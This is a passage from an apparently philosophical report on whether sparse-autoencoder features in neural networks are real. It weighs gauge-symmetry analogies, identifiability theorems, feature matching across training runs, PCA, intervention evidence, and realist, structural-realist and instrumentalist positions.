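where z lists the sources, h lists the activations, P reorders them and D multiplies each by a positive number. Every neuron responds to exactly one source, and only order and positive scale remain open, as in an ordinary ReLU autoencoder.

A second theorem covers networks with fewer neurons than sources. If few sources are active at a time and the class depends on them through a suitable matrix, the activations contain enough information to recover every source, provided we know how the network mixes them. This supports the use of sparse autoencoders, but an autoencoder also has to learn the mixing. In Zhou and Klindt's simulations, a method that learned the mixing matched the sources with a correlation of about 0.86 when one source was active at a time, and less well when more were active.

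They test the theorems directly only on simulated data, where non-negative activations did lead neurons to align with single sources. For real systems, they check an indirect prediction. If the easily interpretable neurons are the ones that have captured true sources, those neurons should be more likely to have a close match in another system. This held for all twelve comparisons between four image models and, more weakly, for three language models. In recordings from the visual cortex of two macaques, the correlations were positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.10 and 0.31). The prediction could also hold for other reasons. For instance, a neuron that responds to something simple and common might be both easy to interpret and easy to match.

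### Disagreement about invariants

Suppose two dictionaries reconstruct every activation vector perfectly but with different contributions. The contributions are a complete set of invariants of the residual group, so no reordering, sign flip or rescaling can turn one dictionary into the other. The dictionaries differ in which parts make up the activation vector. This is not a difference of gauge, just as two vector potentials that give different magnetic fields are not gauge-equivalent.

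In the example of the coloured shapes, suppose blue contributes (1,0) and square contributes (0,1). A blue square is the sum of two features in the small dictionary and a single feature, (1,1), in the large one. Deleting the blue feature from the small dictionary's description leaves (0,1), so later layers still receive the square. Blue can't be deleted separately with the large dictionary, because removing the only active feature leaves (0,0). Researchers who planned experiments with different dictionaries would therefore make different changes to the network.

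*PhysSAE* found an average cosine of only about 0.35 between autoencoders trained from different starting values, and describes the results as "different but equally valid decompositions". This is reasonable if a decomposition is valid whenever it reconstructs the activations. But gauge-equivalent descriptions must also share every invariant. With an average cosine of 0.35, the dictionaries' features largely span different lines, so the dictionaries differ by more than order, sign and scale.

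One could keep the comparison with gauge symmetry by adding more transformations to the group. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features rarely recur individually, but those from different runs lie mostly in the same lower-dimensional part of the activation space. They reproduced this in a simulation with 100 true features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 recurred in nearly every run, while those in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time because each run divided the plane differently. They don't claim that all instability arises this way.

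If we counted every way of dividing up the plane as equivalent, the runs would agree again. But only the sum of the features' contributions would then be invariant, not the individual contributions. We could say how much of an activation vector lies in the plane, but not that the plane contains a particular set of features. Adding these transformations would remove the disagreement, but we would lose the individual features that the comparison was meant to support.

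### Approximate agreement

Trained dictionaries never match exactly, so "the same up to the residual group" has to mean that some transformation in the group brings them close together. Nelson and colleagues' definition expresses this, but any two autoencoders of the same size with bounded coefficients satisfy it if the tolerances are large enough, so it is informative only when the tolerances are specified.

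Free rescaling would let us make any two sets of coefficients look similar, so we have to fix the lengths of the directions or compare contributions. For features with contributions as and br, a natural measure of the difference is

avg(‖as − br‖²) / avg(‖as‖²)

If the directions have length one and the coefficients are identical, this equals 2 − 2cos(a, b). It is 0.02 for a cosine of 0.99, 0.2 for 0.9 and 0.6 for 0.7. The usual threshold of 0.7 therefore accepts pairs whose contributions differ considerably. Lim and colleagues' random rotations show that a cosine of 0.7 is very unlikely to arise by chance, but this doesn't mean one feature could replace the other.

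Whether we can replace one feature with the other depends on the network. A reader with weights w gets w·(as) from one feature and w·(br) from the other, and these numbers differ by at most ‖w‖‖as − br‖. If the two contributions are close enough, every reader gets nearly the same number from both. A larger difference can still be harmless if it lies in a direction that doesn't affect the readers. We would have to intervene on the network to find out, and Lim and colleagues acknowledge that their correlations don't show that matched features play the same causal role.

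The threshold also affects how much agreement we find. Leask and colleagues used 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* reports three measures: the average cosine of the best matches, the share of features with a match above 0.7, and the share that also pass Paulo and Belrose's test with encoder vectors. Reporting several measures is useful because an average alone can't show whether some features match closely and others hardly at all.

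Approximate sameness, unlike exact equivalence, is also not transitive. If one dictionary is an exact relabelling of a second, and the second of a third, then the first is an exact relabelling of the third. If the matches only have to exceed a similarity threshold, the first and third may not match. Gerasimov and colleagues compare every run with a single reference run, and two directions that each have a cosine of 0.7 with the same reference direction can be at right angles to each other. With a threshold of 0.95, the two directions would have a cosine of at least 0.8 with each other.

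## Whether invariant features are real

Suppose that two separately trained dictionaries did match exactly, so that each contained the same contributions as the other. The comparison with physics would then suggest a short argument that their features are real:

1. Quantities that gauge transformations leave unchanged, such as the strength of a magnetic field, are real.
2. Contributions are invariant in the same sense, because reorderings, sign flips and rescalings leave them unchanged.
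3. So contributions are real, and so are features, if a feature is just its contribution to each activation vector.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers use "feature" both for something inside a network and for a property of its input, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The argument here is about features in the first sense. Everyone accepts that activation vectors exist and can be written as sums. The question is whether the network computes with the parts that a dictionary describes, or whether those parts only reflect how a researcher chose to divide the vector.

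### What invariance leaves open

The argument against absolute velocity inferred that it is unreal because it varies under a symmetry. Even if that inference worked for every variant quantity, which Earman denies, it wouldn't follow that every invariant quantity is real. The strength of the magnetic field in Paris multiplied by its strength in Tokyo is gauge-invariant, but nobody regards this product as something real in addition to the two field strengths. *The metaphysics of symmetries* (López 2025) describes a more cautious "motivational" view, on which a symmetry only gives us a reason to look for a clear account of what the equivalent descriptions have in common. On that view, we believe in field strength partly because physicists found such an account.

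Invariant contributions are even easier to find, because every dictionary has them. In the two-feature example, (5,−1) was the sum of (6,0) and (−1,−1) in one dictionary and of (5,0) and (0,−1) in another, and relabelling leaves all four vectors unchanged. If invariance were enough to make a contribution real, all four would be real parts of the same activation vector, along with the contributions from every other invertible dictionary.

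The argument therefore also needs the premise that the data determine a single dictionary, up to relabelling. Comon's theorem establishes this when its conditions hold, but the network might not use a decomposition even if it is unique.

### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) is an older way to divide data into parts. It finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. If Σ is the covariance matrix, these directions are the solutions of

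Σv = λv

where λ is the variance along v. If the variances are all different, each direction is unique apart from its length and sign. Once we fix the lengths at one, only the order and signs remain open, as they do for independent sources with variance one.

In the two-feature example, with independent coefficients of variance one, Σ has rows (5,1) and (1,1). The principal components point along (0.97, 0.23) and (0.23, −0.97), with variances of about 5.24 and 0.76. These components split (5,−1) into (4.51, 1.07) and (0.49, −2.07). The coefficient of the first component is about 1.95s₁ + 1.20s₂, so if the original features stood for French and legal text, this component would respond to both.

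Principal components are unique because of linear algebra, whether the data are rainfall records or the activations of an untrained network, so their uniqueness can't show what a network has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example using BERT, a language model, with random weights. Some principal components of its activations on 300 sentences from film reviews correlated with whether the review was positive, at the 5% significance level. About one in twenty unrelated components would pass that test by chance. The paper deliberately omits the standard correction for testing many components, to imitate a study in which brain scans of a dead salmon seemed to show a response to photographs of people. It also cites a case that may be harder to dismiss, in which sparse autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in randomly initialised transformers.

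Independent components are arguably more informative than principal components, because all data have uncorrelated principal components but only special data can be divided into exactly independent parts. By finding such parts, we would learn something about the activations, but not how later layers use them. If the next layer's only weight vector were (0.97, 0.23), the network would use the first principal component and neither independent feature on its own.

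### Laws, prediction and intervention

We believe in magnetic fields not only because their strength is gauge-invariant, but also because they obey laws, let us predict new phenomena, and have effects we can observe when we change them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar concern in interpretability, where attention is shifting from what researchers can observe inside a model to how those observations support explanations.

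Maxwell's equations determine how fields develop everywhere, whatever produced them. A comparable rule for a feature would be short, give the feature's contribution in terms of features in earlier layers, and hold on inputs that weren't used to find it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, suggest that one published account of how a small network does modular arithmetic (the arithmetic of clock faces) matches the network's activations in roughly this way. Such rules are scarce for language models. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) says that the field has mostly described which mechanisms networks have learned, and that there is much room for work on how and why they form.

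Maxwell's theory also predicted electromagnetic waves about two decades before Hertz produced them. Feature descriptions offer more modest predictions: "mentions of the Louvre" should let us predict which new texts will activate the feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues count a label based on a few selected examples as weak evidence. The evidence is stronger if the label also passes tests on misleading texts, such as ones about other museums in Paris, and distinguishes the feature from similar ones. They add that finding a feature in many dictionaries does not by itself validate its supposed meaning.

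Even a perfect description may concern something the network does not use. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) recount in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a simple classifier can read a word's part of speech from BERT's activations with over 97% accuracy. Yet when researchers removed the information that such classifiers use, BERT predicted words almost as well as before.

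We therefore have to intervene. In the best-known case, recounted in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), researchers amplified Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature, and Claude started talking obsessively about the bridge. This shows that the direction can affect what the model writes, but not that the model normally uses it to write about the bridge.

The difference matters because an intervention can change the output through a route that the network doesn't normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a published case of this, and a small example shows how it can happen. Suppose the first entry of an activation vector is 1 for positive texts and 0 for negative ones, but every later layer ignores it. The second entry is 0 for all texts, although later layers would respond if it changed. A positive text then gives (1,0) and a negative one (0,0). A researcher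 takes the part of (1,0) that lies along the direction (1,1), which is (0.5, 0.5), and adds it to the negative text's activation vector. The second entry becomes 0.5 and the output changes. The direction carries information about sentiment and affects the output, but the network never used that information to produce its output.

A deletion test can also miss a feature that the network uses. If the network has two routes to the same output, deleting a feature on one of them may leave the output unchanged.

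Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They judged this largely from verbs such as "encodes", which some authors may use loosely, so the figure measures wording more than errors. But it suggests that features often lack the kind of evidence we have for field strength, and the argument by analogy can't replace that evidence.

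### Electric and magnetic fields

A quantity may not have to be invariant to be real. Someone standing next to a charged ball detects only an electric field, while someone running past it also detects a magnetic field. Physicists commonly treat both fields as real, although neither is invariant under a change of observer. The fields are equivariant, because we can calculate what the runner detects from her velocity and the first person's measurements.

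López (2023), in *Should physical symmetries guide metaphysics?*, argues that a property can depend on a reference frame and still be real. He thinks symmetries at best help us identify which quantities are fundamental. He also finds it hard to justify conclusions about what is real from a symmetry that physicists stipulated rather than discovered. The same concern applies to features, because the claim that relabelling is the *only* freedom in a dictionary depends on assumptions such as independence.

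If reality required invariance, contributions might not count as real, because changing the layer's coordinates changes them, even though relabelling doesn't. Someone who demanded invariance under both kinds of change would have to reject contributions and count as real only what each feature adds to a reader's sum.

However, equivariance alone can't show that a quantity is real, because a feature's column number is equivariant too. The two cases differ in what the quantity is relative to. The runner's motion is part of the physical world and a layer's coordinates are built into the network's weights, but the order of the columns exists only in the researcher's file. This is a reason to treat contributions as we treat electric fields, and to treat column numbers as mere labels, although contributions still need the kind of support that electric fields have from laws, prediction and intervention.

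### Realism about contributions

On the most direct view, a good dictionary describes parts of the activation vector that the network really computes with. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that we should be realists about features "as variables of computation". They don't identify features with contributions, so the version of this view that does is a reconstruction.

They adapt an argument Hilary Putnam made famous, that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. A network that predicts well on new inputs would likewise be a miracle if nothing inside it corresponded to the world. They then apply the argument to the researcher's explanation of the network. If the explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer, and the activations behave as representations when we intervene on them, it would be a strange coincidence for the explanation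 not to approximately describe the network's own algorithm.

The most encouraging evidence comes from *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026). The paper assumes that there are M "atomic" features, that at most K of them are active on any input, and that every combination of K features occurs in some input. It proves that no well-behaved dictionary can describe every input exactly with fewer active features. A dictionary with fewer than M features needs at least 2K active features on some input, and one with the same M and K can differ from the atomic dictionary only in the order of its features.

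The requirement that every combination occurs is strong. The coloured shapes violate it because no shape is both red and green. This is why the dictionary of nine combinations could be sparser than the one with separate colours and shapes. Peng and colleagues emphasise that the theorem doesn't prove that atomic features exist. But they derive testable predictions from a related theorem, according to which larger dictionaries should recover more and more of the most common atoms.

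Researchers trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on two models that turn texts into vectors, one from Google's Gemini family and one called Nemotron. About 70% of the directions in autoencoders with 4,096 features had a match, with a cosine of at least 0.7, in every larger autoencoder. When the autoencoders were trained on different collections of text, such as one based on Wikipedia and one that excluded it, between 26% and 59% of directions matched. At most 15% of principal components did, and typically 1%. This answers the objection from PCA well, because principal components are unique for each collection of texts but change when the texts change.

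Features that disappeared in medium-sized dictionaries sometimes returned in larger ones. In the smallest Gemini dictionary, a feature for the initial letter "a" was active on 96% of test items beginning with "ab". The closest equivalent was active on only 24% of them in the dictionary with 2,048 features, and on 95% in the one with 131,072. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed more active features in the smaller dictionaries, so an overly strict sparsity limit may have caused it.

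These results cover only two models, each of which produces a single vector for a whole text. Peng and colleagues call the internal layers of language models a natural next step. Under the theory, features go unmatched because they are rare in one of the collections, so a low match rate would not easily refute it. More common features did match more often, which supports the theory.

A more serious difficulty follows from the theory itself. Suppose a "potatoes" feature is active only when a "food" feature is. Let f and p be their directions, and let their coefficients on a recipe be 1 and 2. Then

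1·f + 2·p = 3·f + 2·(p − f)

On the right, the direction for potatoes has changed from p to p − f, and the coefficient of food is now 3 because it includes the coefficient of potatoes. We can do the same on every input. Both descriptions have non-negative coefficients and the same active features, but food contributes f in one and 3f in the other, so relabelling the features can't turn one description into the other.

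Peng and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that, for features in such a hierarchy, we can recover only the inputs that activate each one. They found 114,762 pairs of broader and narrower features in their largest Gemini dictionary, so the problem may be common. A realist about contributions would need a further reason, perhaps from the network's readers, to prefer one of the two descriptions. Trained dictionaries also differ in the contributions they assign for other reasons, and *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that no general theorem shows that the recovered features are a model's "unique and complete internal ontology".

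### Structural realism

Some scientific theories succeed for a while and then turn out to be wrong about what exists. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (Culcu, 2025) recounts John Worrall's proposal that scientists keep the mathematical structure of such theories even when they abandon the entities. For example, physicists still use Augustin-Jean Fresnel's equations for the reflection of light, although they no longer believe in the ether that Fresnel thought light travelled through. Structural realists conclude that we should believe in the relations a theory describes and be more cautious about the things it relates.

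Joshi and colleagues suggest that results such as Comon's theorem fit structural realism well. They think we can identify the structure defined by a representation's invariants, and that this structure needn't correspond to a unique set of true hidden variables. Which structure we can find depends on what we can do to the system. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet.

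On a stricter version, *only* relations among features are real. This version is a reconstruction, modelled on Steven French's view that physics describes a structure without underlying objects. Its best support comes from matching features across different models, whose directions we can't compare. About 11,000 features of Peng and colleagues' largest Gemini dictionary still had counterparts in the largest Nemotron one, with coefficients that correlated at 0.7 or more across texts. If the models share something, it must be a pattern of relations, but the pattern is far from complete, since these features make up only about 8% of each dictionary.

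Rotating both directions in the two-feature example by 90 degrees shows what the strict version leaves out. The directions (2,0) and (1,1) become (0,2) and (−1,1). All lengths, angles, coefficients and correlations stay the same, and so do all relations between the two features. But the activation vector changes from (5,−1) to (1,5), and a reader with the weights (1,2) now computes 11 instead of 3, so the network behaves differently.

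A structural realist can add the features' relations to inputs and readers, as Joshi and colleagues' emphasis on interaction suggests. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) similarly assumes that a matching pattern of relations isn't enough for representation unless the system exploits it. French faces a related problem in physics. Chakravartty says in *Physics, metaphysics, dispositions, and symmetries* (2019) that French needs an account of causal relations partly because physical structure would otherwise be hard to distinguish from pure mathematics.

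Chakravartty prefers to start with properties. When we find that certain properties always occur together, he sees no harm in saying we have found an object. In a neural network, we could likewise call a direction, a set of inputs and an effect on later layers a "feature" if they reliably go together. It would then be unclear how much of structural realism remains, since contributions and their effects would be as real as the relations between them.

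Few people in machine learning seem to have explicitly adopted structural realism. Culcu classified the philosophical assumptions of five papers and found it in none of them, but he did the classification alone, and none of the papers was about sparse autoencoders.

### Realism relative to a statistical model

Another option is to choose a statistical model first and define features within it. If we assume that activations are sums of independent sources, then the directions of those sources are facts about the activations. Joshi and colleagues discuss reading this assumption as a mathematical statement of which features are interesting, not as a claim about ultimate reality. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating explanations as parameters of a statistical model, with error bars and a comparison with random networks. Neither paper calls this view realism, so the label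 is this report's interpretation.

This position explains why researchers with different methods can both be right. In the two-feature example, one reports the independent directions (2,0) and (1,1), and the other reports the principal components (0.97, 0.23) and (0.23, −0.97). Each correctly answers a different question about the same data. The position also makes assumptions explicit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who are realists, likewise stress that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes that features are sparse and linear.

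The drawback of this position is its very low standard for calling a feature real. Principal components qualify, and so does the output of any other method with a unique answer, even when the method is applied to a random network. We can rule out some models because they fit badly. For instance, if the recovered sources are strongly dependent, the independence model is wrong for this layer. But PCA doesn't need that assumption, so the data can't rule it out in the same way. On this position, we can say what each method has measured, but we still don't know which of the measured quantities the network computes with.

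### Instrumentalism

Instrumentalists set aside the question of whether invariant features are real. *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?* (2020) describes instrumentalism about representations in the brain as the view that they are useful fictions, and we can say the same of features. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* comes close to this view by favoring a pragmatic approach that values explanations for their use in prediction, manipulation and control.

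Williams and colleagues also want to judge decompositions by how well they support understanding, prediction and intervention, and reject the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. But they are pluralists rather than instrumentalists. They compare features to the parts of a living body, which biologists can study as organs, cells or molecules without deciding which is most real.

Instrumentalism is attractive to anyone who has to choose between dictionaries, because it lets them use whichever dictionary of the coloured shapes works better for the task. The same information can help with one task and get in the way of another. Lamsiyah and colleagues mention that removing information about a text's language helps a search engine find texts with the same meaning, while strengthening it helps control which language a model writes in.

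Instrumentalism is less natural here than in physics, where nobody can directly see disputed entities such as electrons. A researcher can read every activation and weight in a network, and once she has a dictionary she can calculate each feature's contribution exactly. The only thing she cannot observe is whether the network's computation is organised around these contributions, and she can test that by intervening.

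Joshi and colleagues object that a feature that succeeds on one task may fail on others, and that we need to know what it corresponds to to predict when it will fail. For example, an instrumentalist has reason to keep the direction (1,1) because intervening along it is useful for changing the output. But if she also used it to monitor the network, it would give a high reading for every positive text, even though the network doesn't use the entry responsible for that reading. She could discover this by trial and error and keep the direction only for steering, whereas someone who first checked which entries the later layers use would know it in advance.
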